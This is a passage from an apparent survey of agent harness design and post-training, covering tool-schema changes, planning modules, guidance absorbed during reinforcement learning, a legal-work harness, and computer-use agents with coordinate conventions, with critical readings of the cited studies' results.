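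Some failures occur regardless of the quality of the model's output. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code because the context length they were trained for conflicted with a limit built into the harness. Thangarajah and colleagues fixed this by scaling the context length, and the table shows the scores after the fix. They also tried to run their own model in Codex. The proxy answered every call successfully, but the Codex program stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no patches, so they left it out. Recording these cases as zeros in a benchmark would wrongly attribute connection faults to the models.

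*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports both calls the harness could not read and a failure that translating the calls would not fix. The paper compares its own model with Scale-SWE and OpenSWE-32B, two open coding models with similar published scores. One of the test harnesses was Kimi-CLI, Moonshot AI's command-line agent, which none of the three models' developers had used to collect training data.

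| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | 64.0% | malformed calls | malformed calls |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 3.6% |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1% | 64.3% | 45.0% |

Like SWE-Lego in OpenCode, Scale-SWE wrote malformed tool calls outside OpenHands, but did worse, getting no score. OpenSWE-32B still wrote valid calls in Kimi-CLI but solved only 3.6% of the problems. A translator would have nothing to correct there, because the harness could already read the calls.

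Peng and colleagues attribute both failures to training in a single harness, which they say doesn't teach a model skills that work in any harness. This is plausible for OpenSWE-32B. The evidence doesn't show it for Scale-SWE, because its calls never ran and so its ability to fix bugs wasn't tested. Peng and colleagues do report the same pattern in a controlled experiment of their own, but the three models in the table differ in much besides their harnesses. Orchard-SWE, for example, learned from runs in two harnesses, but also from two teacher models and two collections of tasks.

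It isn't certain which harness OpenSWE-32B's fall should be measured from, because the table lists its 62.4% under OpenHands, while another table in the same paper lists that score under SWE-agent. There is also no score for its untrained base in Kimi-CLI. If the base would have solved even less there, training didn't destroy any skill, and the model just never learned one that works in Kimi-CLI. A low score shows lost skill only if the trained model does worse than its own base in the same harness, while making calls that the harness accepts.

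A low score after a swap therefore calls for two checks, both of which papers often leave out. The first is to count the share of tool calls that the harness accepted, which is easy to do from the trajectories. The second is to score the untrained base model in the new harness, which takes another full run of the benchmark.

### A controlled test with household tasks

Comparisons between published models can't separate the effect of the harness from the effects of other differences. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, controlled both the training and the harness, but used a much simpler task. Their experiments ran in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent gets instructions such as "Heat a mug and put on the coffee table". The agent moves around, opens containers and picks things up by calling one of 13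 tools. There are 3,553 training tasks and 274 test tasks of six types.

They built three harnesses that give the model increasing amounts of help:

- The low harness describes each tool in one line and returns only the plain observation after each step.
- The middle harness also lists, after each step, the tools that the agent can use at that moment.
- The high harness adds longer tool descriptions, which explain for instance that the agent must open a fridge before taking anything out of it. It also states what the agent is carrying.

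Kim and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 using only reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. They used GRPO and a variant of it, GiGPO, which also compares steps taken from the same situation in different attempts so it can credit individual steps.

After training, they changed the tool schema without changing what the agent could do. The prompt described the new tools each time.

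| Schema | The call for going to drawer 1 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` | Used for all training |
| v1.1 | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` | New names for tools and arguments |
| v2.0 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` | The 13 tools merged into 5 |

The next table shows success rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each trained model was tested on all three schemas at the harness level it had trained with.

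| Training | Harness | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Middle | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | High | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Low | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | High | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Low | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | High | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

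The merged schema is no harder in itself, since the untrained model did better with v2.0 than with v1.0 in all three harnesses. Every trained model did worse with v2.0, so the drop comes from something the models learned in training.

The worst case is the model trained with GRPO in the low harness, which fell from 55.6% to 2.7%. Without training, the same model would have solved 13.5%. Kim and colleagues tested twelve trained models with v2.0 across both model sizes, and only one other fell below its untrained base, by 0.2 points. Renaming the tools barely hurt the larger models, but it lowered the score of the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in the low harness from 56.0% to 19.7%.

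The 7-billion-parameter model's drop in performance comes entirely from the changed interface. The experiment's design rules out that the model forgot how to find its way around a kitchen. If one showed it the old tool descriptions and had a small program convert its calls to the new schema, nothing would have changed for the model since training, and it would again solve about 55.6% of the tasks.

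Kim and colleagues looked at the individual calls of the three larger GiGPO models. With v2.0, the harness rejected 81.2% of the calls from the model trained in the low harness and 75.1% from the one trained in the middle harness. Where the harness expected `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="shelf 1")`, one model wrote `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, a tool that exists in neither the old schema nor the new one. A person can easily tell what the call was meant to do, but a fixed table of old and new names wouldn't catch it, because the model made the name up. A translator would also have to change the prompt so that it still lists the tools the model was trained with.

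The model trained in the high harness wrote valid calls 95.7% of the time. About a third of those calls still failed because the agent attempted an action that was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a container it hadn't opened. Its success rate fell by 17.3 points, compared with 47.8 for the model trained in the low harness and 45.2 for the one trained in the middle harness. The same schema change can thus lead to both unreadable calls and poor choices, in proportions that depend on the training.

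Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that training in an informative harness makes a model more robust. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the model trained in the high harness also had that harness's help during the test, including detailed descriptions of the new tools. The same help raised even the untrained model's score from 13.5% to 35.8%. More help didn't always raise scores, since with GRPO the middle harness gave a higher score under v2.0 than the high one. Some of the help is also unrealistic, because the list of usable tools comes straight from the simulator, while a coding harness can't determine in advance which commands will succeed.

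They repeated the schema test with the smaller model on WebShop, a simulated online store, by splitting one general clicking tool into five specialized ones. With GiGPO, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 33.5% in a low-information harness and from 65.3% to 61.9% in one that also displayed the options selected so far. In the low-information harness, the average number of turns rose from 5.0 to 10.6.

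Ordinary harness updates may disrupt a trained model less than v2.0 did. Thangarajah and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model in Claude Code 2.0.76, then ran it in 2.1.73, which has updated tool schemas. The model solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in the old version and 54.6% in the new one. They didn't run the untrained model in the new version, so it's unclear how much the update itself helped.

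### Adding a better harness after training

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a better harness helps a model that was trained in a poor one. They took the models trained in the low harness and evaluated them in the middle and high ones, keeping the original tool schema so that every tool call the models had learned remained valid.

The larger model trained with GRPO did not improve when given a better harness after training. It scored 55.6% in the low harness, 55.5% in the middle one and 55.4% in the high one. Models trained in the middle and high harnesses from the start scored 76.2% and 77.9%, which is 20.7 and 22.5 points higher. For the other combinations of model, algorithm and harness, the gap ranged from 3.4 to 14.5 points.

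The same help had raised the untrained model's score from 7.4% in the low harness to 29.0% in the high one. After the model was trained in the low harness, the new information in its input made no difference to its score. This is close to what the KwaiKAT team calls context-structure overfitting, although here the context gained new lines and kept its old order. A translator could not fix this, because the calls were already in the right format.

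One type of task, in which the agent has to find an object and examine it under a lamp, accounts for nearly half of the 20.7 points. Before training, the model solved 18.3% of these tasks in the low harness. After GRPO in the low harness it solved none, even when the middle or high harness was added. A model trained in the middle harness solved 86.0%. The model trained with GRPO in the low harness lost skill in the strict sense, since it did worse than its own base in the harness it had trained in. This may be an accident of one training run, though. The three random seeds behind each score appear to vary the evaluation and not the training, and the model trained with GiGPO in the same low harness solved 75.3% of these tasks.

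A little more training recovered part of the difference. Kim and colleagues trained the smaller models for 100 more steps in the new harness, a fifth of the original training. With GiGPO, this raised the score in the high harness from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for a model trained there throughout. In the middle harness, the score rose only from 69.3% to 71.5%, compared with 83.2% for a model trained there throughout.

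The harness also affected how well models handled new kinds of tasks. When Kim and colleagues trained the larger model with GiGPO only on tasks that involve placing two objects, it solved 28.8% of all test tasks in the low harness and 73.4% in the high one. As with the schema change, the model trained in the high harness was also tested in it.

Kim and colleagues recommend designing the harness before training and treating it as part of the training recipe. They limit this advice to small and medium open models trained for a fixed workflow, a setup a company might use for a cheap specialized agent.

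### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model more opportunity to copy a harness's conventions because it reinforces every token the teacher wrote, including the brackets and argument names in tool calls, even when the student already writes them almost every time.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO works differently, because the advantages in a group of attempts add up to zero. Suppose that all attempts begin with the same correctly formatted call *a* in the same situation *s*. The call's total contribution to the gradient is then

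Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(a | s) = ∇ log π_θ(a | s) · Σᵢ Aᵢ = 0

Reinforcement learning mainly reinforces what separates good attempts from bad ones, so it stops reinforcing a convention once every attempt follows it. This is exactly true only for identical calls in identical situations, and only if the algorithm weights all attempts equally. Reinforcement learning should therefore tie a model less tightly to its harness, if the model mastered the format early.

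*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Its agents build machine-learning models for competitions like those on the website Kaggle. Reinforcement learning had been impractical for such tasks because running the agent's code once took nearly 200 seconds on average. Zhou and colleagues generated artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each, which cut the time to under 15 seconds.

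The three trained models were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. On MLE-bench-lite, a set of past competitions, the share of tasks on which they earned a medal was 20.3% to 66.9% higher than after supervised fine-tuning. They also did better in harnesses they had not trained in, improving by up to 32.4% on a score based on rank against human competitors. All of these percentages are relative, so a rise from 10% to 12% of tasks would count as a 20% improvement. The 32.4% is the largest gain in an unfamiliar harness, and by itself it doesn't show that models lose more in a swap after supervised fine-tuning.

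The household experiments show that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model can handle new tools. Kim and colleagues trained only with reinforcement learning, and one of their models still fell to 2.7% when its tools changed. Their models initially solved between 1.3% and 29.0% of the tasks, so early training probably had to teach them a lot about the tools. As long as some attempts use a tool correctly and others don't, the advantages favor the harness's conventions, and the penalty for invalid actions adds to this. Once every attempt follows the conventions, this pressure ends, but the model may already have stopped using the alternatives.

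## How planning moves from the harness into the model

Planning is a good test case for absorption, in which a trained model learns to do what its harness used to do for it. Early harnesses did much of an agent's planning, but reasoning models now do a lot of it themselves. Researchers have begun to measure what happens when the harness's planning support is removed.

### What planning modules did

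ReAct, the 2022 loop of reasoning, acting and observing, has no separate planning stage. The model picks one action at a time, so on a long task it can drift from the goal. Developers responded by adding planning modules.

The usual design was plan-then-execute. *Deep Research*, a 2025 survey of research agents, describes a planner that takes a question and some context and produces a list of steps before the agent carries any of them out. In *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (2025), a planning module breaks the task into subtasks, and an action module turns each one into something executable. Some planners also revise the remaining steps based on feedback from earlier actions.

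Designs differed in how strictly they separated planning from acting. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls ReWOO, a 2023 system, the extreme case because it planned every action up front. That is awkward for fixing bugs, since the agent often doesn't know which file matters until it has searched the code. Plan-and-Act, from 2025, used one model to plan and another to act.

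In Reflexion, also from 2023, after a failed attempt the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong, and the harness added the note to the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights didn't change, so a run without the note didn't benefit from the earlier failure.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a planner with six modules, each run by a language model, for jobs such as splitting up the task, proposing actions, spotting errors and predicting the results of actions. In the paper's notation, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 each consist of a single reasoning module.

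### How a model learns to plan without a planner

Reinforcement learning can teach planning even if nobody grades the plans. The model's written reasoning is part of its output, so training can reinforce it along with the tool calls. Suppose the model writes "reproduce the crash first, then check who else calls this function" in some of its attempts to fix a bug, and those attempts pass the tests more often than the others. GRPO then makes this kind of reasoning more likely.

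The model can also reason again after every tool result, so if a test fails for an unexpected reason, the model can drop its plan on the next turn. A plan-then-execute harness replans only at the points its designer specified.

Developers can still train a model to put its plan in a fixed place. *DeepPlanner* (2025) trains a web research agent to write its plan in a marked block, separate from its other reasoning. The agent must write one in the first round and may revise it later. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agents that learn abilities such as planning in training, looks ahead instead to planning inside the network's hidden activations, without lengthy written steps. It also lists transferring planning skills from one domain to another as an open challenge.

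Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit planning. Explicit planning means writing a plan before acting. Implicit planning is how the agent divides and orders its work turn by turn, including when it stops exploring and what it does after a failure. An experiment that removes a planning module removes explicit planning, but the model may still plan implicitly.

### Taking the planning module away

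In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a planning module and kept the rest of the harness fixed. The module prompts the model to write a plan before its first action, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and shows it the current version on every turn. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one model from Mistral on SWE-bench Verified.

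| Model | Pass rate without module | Pass rate with module | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

The module nearly doubled the weakest model's pass rate. The other three models did slightly worse with it, but the differences were not statistically significant. It cut costs by about 30% for the two strongest models.

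The trajectories suggest that the module mostly kept the weakest model from stopping early. With the module, the median run length rose from 5 turns to 40, and the share of runs that ended without any file edits fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. A simple instruction to keep going might have achieved some of this, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

For the largest Nemotron model, the module shortened the median run from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model did less checking after an edit. Fan and colleagues call those checks redundant. They may be right, but the pass rate fell by 2 points, so a few of the checks may have been useful.

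This is close to the absorption test from the first section, but with weaker and stronger models in place of older and newer ones. The strong models did about as well without the module. But size is only a rough measure of ability, and Fan and colleagues ran each setting once. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the module added 4.5 points for the smallest model and nothing for the others, and none of the differences was significant.

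### Taking away the instructions

A harness can also supply the plan. SWE-agent's standard prompt includes instructions to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues tested four models on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified with these instructions removed or altered. Two were reasoning models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. The others were DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and Devstral-small, Mistral's small coding model.

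Without the instructions, Devstral mostly went through the same four stages in the same order. GPT-5 mini followed much of the sequence but often skipped reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models tended to go straight from finding the code to patching it. All four solved fewer problems, but the drop was small for Devstral and GPT-5 mini and large for R1. Removing the instructions hurts a model less if training has already taught it the procedure, and R1's ability to reason at length evidently didn't supply the missing steps.

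Models generally did worse with a bad plan than with no plan. When Liu and colleagues deleted only the reproduction stage from the plan, Devstral and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often than they did with no plan at all, and their success rates fell notably. (R1's results with altered plans are weak evidence about planning, because it began to write malformed tool calls, in 349 cases for this plan.) Models also failed to follow instructions that conflicted with their usual behavior. Devstral still reproduced bugs first when told to patch first and reproduce afterward. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, so models can lose track of even a familiar procedure during a long run.

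In this study, following the plan closely was linked to success for some models but not others. Devstral and R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in the runs that solved the problem. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference, and GPT-5 mini tended to follow the plan slightly less closely in successful runs, because it kept closer to the plan on harder problems. Thangarajah and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as showing that plan quality and adherence are the main drivers of success, but the published results are more mixed.

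### Asking recent models to plan first

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested a "plan first" prompt on three recent OpenAI models. Their benchmark has 36 programming problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and has to extend its own earlier code. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.

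| Model | Solved, plain prompt | Solved, plan first | Core tests passed, plain prompt | Core tests passed, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 8.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 62.8% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 8.2% | 66.8% | 67.3% |

The right-hand columns show how many checkpoints passed all tests of the functions named in the specification. Planning helped very slightly by that measure, but the share of checkpoints with no failures at all went down. The planned code was also better organized, with less of its complexity concentrated in a few large functions.

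GPT-5.5's drop is 13 checkpoints, from 29 to 16, and checkpoints within a problem depend on each other. The plain-prompt scores also come from each model's best run with that prompt, which may exaggerate the drop. The results are decent evidence that a planning prompt no longer improves correctness much for these models, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

OpenAI's advice also reflects this shift. In its guide to GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI (2025) wrote that training had built in many practices that users once had to prompt for, and that too much prompting could lower quality. In later guidance on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tells harness builders to remove any request for the model to announce a plan up front, because such requests can make the model stop before the work is done. This advice concerns plans that the model communicates to the user, and the model can still plan in its reasoning.

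OpenAI nevertheless recommends Codex's Plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. In this mode, Codex gathers context and asks the user questions before it starts. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* also provides a template for written plans, which it calls ExecPlans, and notes that Codex was not trained on the term. These plans are partly meant to keep the user informed and pin down what the user wants. Better reasoning doesn't remove that need, because the model can't work out a preference the user never stated.

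Anthropic offers a similar example, though the evidence is secondhand. It built a harness for long programming projects with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and divided the work into chunks called "sprints". According to Zapvol's *Multi-Agent Harness*, Anthropic dropped the sprints when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with better long-range planning, and the results were as good or better.

### Changing who writes the plan

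Thangarajah and colleagues tested more directly how much a plan helps. They changed only the source of the plan, keeping the same harness (Claude Code) and the same executor, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is not a reasoning model. The planner could explore the repository for up to 500 turns but could not change any code. The executor then had 100 turns to fix the bug, the same as in the runs without a plan.

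| Source of the plan | Pass rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The executor itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The lower Opus score comes from runs in which Opus handled all of Claude Code's internal calls during planning. The higher one comes from Claude Code's default setting, which may send simple jobs to a lighter model. Sonnet scored 57.8% in both settings.

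The standard error of the difference between two scores in this table is roughly 3 points, if we treat the runs as independent samples. The 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans is therefore far too large to be chance, but the 5.4-point gain from the executor's own plans is less certain.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gain from Sonnet's plans entirely to plan quality. Only the plans changed, but a plan can contain much more than a sensible order of work. After exploring the repository, Sonnet may know which function is at fault and how to fix it, and can include both in the plan. It may also remember the fix, since OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce some of this benchmark's solutions. The executor then only has to apply the fix. To separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the fix, one could compare the full plans with versions that keep the steps but leave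 out file names and proposed changes.

### Why Sonnet's plans worked better than Opus's

Opus 4.5's plans did not help more than Sonnet's, even though Opus is the more capable model overall. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus wrote plans suited to a more capable model than the one executing them. An instruction such as "make the date handling consistent" may be enough for a strong model, while a 30-billion-parameter executor may need the plan to specify which function to change and what it should return. They also suggest that Sonnet's style suits Claude Code, which mostly runs models of Sonnet's class.

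Either explanation could be right, but Sonnet's lead over Opus may also be noise. The lead is 1.8 points in the default setting and 3.6 in the other, or 9 and 18 problems out of 500, and Opus's score moved by 9 problems when only the routing setting changed. Thangarajah and colleagues didn't score the plans directly or try them with executors of different sizes. If the first explanation is correct, Opus's plans should catch up with Sonnet's as the executor gets stronger.

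A plan is harder to fit to the executor when the planner is a separate model, because the planner has to predict what the executor can do. A model that learns to plan through reinforcement learning gets its reward only if it can also carry out the plan.

### Training the executor to plan

Thangarajah and colleagues next tried to train the planning into the executor's weights. They used 576 Claude Code runs in which GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, planned a fix for each bug and then carried it out. They trained one copy of the executor on the planning turns alone and another on both planning and execution. The second copy's scores without a plan are in the previous section.

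| Training data | No plan at test time | Own plan at test time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning turns only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

Training on planning turns alone raised the pass rate by 11 points, even when the model wrote no plan during the test. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model had learned implicit planning, meaning how to divide the work and when to move from exploring to acting. The copy also trained on execution gained another 3 points when it wrote a plan, which they take as evidence that it had learned to use explicit plans too.

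Much of the 11-point gain may simply come from practice at finding the relevant code and writing valid tool calls, which help whether or not the model writes a plan. The planning data consists of 14,162 turns from 576 problems, or about 25 per problem. Most of these must be steps on the way to a plan, in which GLM-4.7 searches the repository and reads files with Claude Code's tools. A model that imitates these steps practices both skills.

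The training may also have passed on some of GLM-4.7's general skill. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of general exposure to successful runs. They list missing comparisons, such as training on execution turns alone, on the same number of tokens, or on deliberately bad plans. If execution turns alone produced the same gain, planning would explain little of it.

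The evidence that the two kinds of planning can be separated is also weak. With a written plan, the first copy solved 3 fewer problems out of 500 and the second copy solved 15 more, and neither change is clearly larger than chance would produce.

As in the runs without a plan, the gains were smaller outside Claude Code. When both the trained and untrained models wrote their own plans, training on planning and execution added 7.6 points in Claude Code, 5.2 in mini-swe-agent and 2.0 in OpenCode. The larger gains in the paper's summary (13.0, 7.0 and 3.4 points) come from comparing the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. In the newer version of Claude Code, the trained model scored 57.2% with its own plans, but there is again no untrained score for comparison.

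In Claude Code, writing a plan added 5.4 points before this training and 3.0 after it. The benefit should shrink if the model has absorbed planning, and it did, though the drop was small. In the other two harnesses, the benefit grew slightly, by 0.4 and 1.4 points, so it is hard to argue that the model had absorbed a planning skill that works in every harness.

### Guidance that disappears after training

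*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested absorption by giving a model written guidance during reinforcement learning and removing it afterward. The guidance includes general principles, procedures for particular types of tasks, and common mistakes and how to fix them. It resembles Reflexion's notes, except that the model's weights change while the guidance is in the prompt.

The method deals with a weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* independent attempts contains both successes and failures is

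1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With groups of eight, as in these experiments, this is about 34% when *p* is 0.05 and 99% when *p* is 0.5. Guidance that raises a weak model's success rate can therefore make far more of its attempts useful for training.

Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that showed it how to use such guidance, then began reinforcement learning without any. A separate model with fixed weights compared successful and failed attempts and proposed changes to the guidance. When the success rate on a type of task was low, the separate model added guidance. When the rate was moderate, it mainly revised the guidance to address the remaining failures, and when the rate was high, it removed what had become redundant. At the end, the researchers deleted whatever guidance was left.

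The table shows success rates, averaged over three seeds, for two small Qwen2.5 models after training on ALFWorld's household tasks and the WebShop online store.

| Model and environment | PATS, guidance kept | PATS, guidance removed | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 79.1% | 80.7% | 67.9% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 90.0% | 89.3% | 71.7% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 59.5% | 56.3% | 52.8% |
| 7B, WebShop | 78.2% | 78.4% | 57.6% |

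Removing the guidance made almost no difference, except perhaps for the smaller model in WebShop, where scores varied widely between seeds. SkillRL, which keeps adding to its library of advice, left models more dependent on that library. Without it, the larger model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 84.8%, and the smaller model's fell from 71.9% to 47.4%.

Guidance during reinforcement learning accounts for about 7 of the 13 points by which PATS leads GRPO on ALFWorld. The smaller model reached 73.6% when it went through the same preliminary fine-tuning but then trained without guidance.

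A smaller experiment by Shi and colleagues tested a model partway through this process. After 50 training steps with fixed guidance, the model succeeded 23.0% of the time without the guidance, compared with 17.7% for a model that had never had it. Restoring the guidance raised the success rate to 34.4%. These figures are noisy, but they suggest that the model had absorbed some of the guidance and still needed the rest.

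PATS shows that small models can absorb written procedures for a narrow set of tasks. ALFWorld has only six types of task, and one procedure works for many problems of the same type. The tools, history and action format also stayed the same when the guidance was removed, so the model never had to adapt to a new harness.

### A legal harness that mostly stayed outside the model

For a project at Stanford, students tried to move a much more elaborate procedure into a model. They built a harness for legal work that classifies the task, ties each output to a source document, makes the model write structured notes before the final document, and runs a loop to check and repair the result. They tested it with Qwen3.5-9B on a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which another language model judges the work against detailed criteria.

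Before any training, the legal harness raised the share of criteria the model met from 40.29% to 69.14%. The students then trained the model in four ways and tested it in Harvey's plain default harness.

| Model | Criteria met in the default harness |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.29% |
| Imitating runs from the legal harness | 39.91% |
| Matching a teacher's token probabilities on the teacher's runs | 37.22% |
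| Matching a teacher's token probabilities on the model's own runs | 45.85% |
| GRPO, with the judge's verdicts as reward | 67.49% |

The middle two methods used a model working with the legal harness as the teacher. Three of the four methods carried little or none of the gain over to the default harness. The model that imitated legal-harness runs still met 62.67% of the criteria with that harness, so it could follow the procedure when prompted. It probably came to rely on the legal harness to plan the work, which the default harness doesn't do.

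GRPO nearly matched the legal harness's score, but that doesn't show that the harness's procedure had moved into the weights. The reward depended only on the finished work, so the model could have found another way to satisfy the criteria. GPT-5.4-mini judged both the training runs and the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Absolute performance was also low, with no version of the 9-billion-parameter model meeting every criterion on any of the 188 test tasks.

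The students also tried the legal harness with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. It met 85.48% of the criteria in the default harness and 75.63% in the legal one, a drop of almost 10 points. The students had developed the legal harness around the small model, whose score rose by nearly 29 points with the same procedure.

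## Computer-use agents: from assembled modules to one trained model

Early computer-use agents also had a separate module for planning, and another for finding things on a screen, which coding agents hardly need to do. Single trained models now do both jobs, although agents assembled from modules still hold some of the top scores.

A computer-use agent uses ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It runs in the same loop as a coding agent, except that the harness sends the model a screenshot at each step and the model returns an action such as `left_click(1440, 810)` or `type("March report")`. The harness carries out the action, usually on a virtual machine, and takes a new screenshot.

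*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most developers use. It has 369 tasks in real applications, and a program checks the result of each. People solved about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at the time solved 12%, mainly because models had trouble locating things on the screen and lacked knowledge of how the applications worked. In July 2025 the team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, so earlier scores aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

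### A planner, a locator and a memory

In the assembled design, a general model plans and a second model finds the right spot on the screen, a task called grounding. *Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example from the company Simular.

A "manager" model first splits the task into subgoals. A "worker" model takes the first subgoal and chooses one action at a time, describing the target in words, such as "the Save button at the bottom of the dialog". A locating model then uses this description and the screenshot to find the target's coordinates. When this is too imprecise, one module uses text recognition to find the start and end of a passage, and another writes values directly into spreadsheet cells. After each subgoal, the manager uses the new screenshot to revise the rest of the plan. A memory store supplies notes from earlier tasks and information from the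 web.

The first version, *Agent S* (2024), had already improved GPT-4o's results in most applications. The success rate rose from 6.7% to 40.0% in an email program and from 0% to 23.1% in an image editor, but fell from 4.3% to 2.1% in spreadsheets.

### One model for the whole interaction

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that assembled agents depend on hand-written rules and break easily. UI-TARS-2 is a single model that reads the screenshot, reasons about it and writes the coordinates itself.

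Recordings of people using computers rarely include their reasons, so ByteDance asked people to think aloud while they worked on their own machines. It trained the model on this and other data, then used reinforcement learning on whole interactions. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on OSWorld from 43.0% to 47.5%, and on AndroidWorld, a set of smartphone tasks, from 64.6% to 73.3%. Most of the practice tasks were in a web browser, so these gains show that the skills carried over to other software. But the basic actions stayed much the same, so the gains don't measure transfer to a new harness.

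ByteDance didn't train one model on everything at once. It trained separate copies for browsing, general screen work, games and other areas, and then took a weighted average of their weights:

θ_merged = Σₖ αₖ θₖ, where the αₖ are non-negative and add up to 1

The merged model did almost as well in each area as the best specialist. The specialists are still modules of a kind during training, but replacing one in the finished model requires merging again.

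OpenAI and Anthropic also offered single models for computer use. Agashe and colleagues compared these with Agent S2 on the original OSWorld in early 2025, allowing at most 50 steps per task.

| Agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| UI-TARS, 72 billion parameters | 24.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer use | 26.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 32.6% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.5% |

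Agent S2 combined Claude with the same UI-TARS model, which it used as its visual locator, and the combination beat either model alone. Agent S2 led OpenAI's agent by only about seven tasks.

Developers have since moved computer use into their general models. According to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google had previously offered it only in a separate Gemini 2.5 model. Yu and colleagues trained a small model for computer use, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, in a modified version of Moonshot AI's harness, using 795 recorded runs and 252 tasks for reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 37.7% of OSWorld-Verified, compared with 29.4% for a Qwen model of the same size that lacked this training but was allowed more steps.

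### A click that lands in the wrong place

A model that writes coordinates depends on its harness in a way that a model describing targets in words does not. Suppose the screen is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, and the center of a Save button is at pixel (1440, 810). One model has learned to give positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. The button is three quarters of the way across and three quarters of the way down, so the model writes `left_click(750, 750)`. Its native harness converts this back to pixels:

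x = 750 / 1000 × 1920 = 1440

y = 750 / 1000 × 1080 = 810

Now someone moves the model to a harness that expects pixel coordinates. The harness clicks at (750, 750), which is 690 pixels too far left and 60 too high. It reports no error, because the call is valid. The next screenshot shows that the file hasn't been saved, and the model may click the same spot again or look for another way to save.

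The error shrinks toward the top left corner. For a menu at pixel (48, 27), the model outputs (25, 25), which may be close enough to work, so the agent seems to fail at random. Counting rejected tool calls, a useful check for coding agents, doesn't reveal the cause.

Resolution can cause the same problem. If the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720, a model that works in pixels puts the Save button at (960, 540), and the harness has to multiply both numbers by 1.5. If it doesn't, the click lands in the center of the screen. Either mistake takes one line of arithmetic to fix. But converting coordinates can't restore detail the model never saw, such as a minus sign that disappeared when the image shrank.

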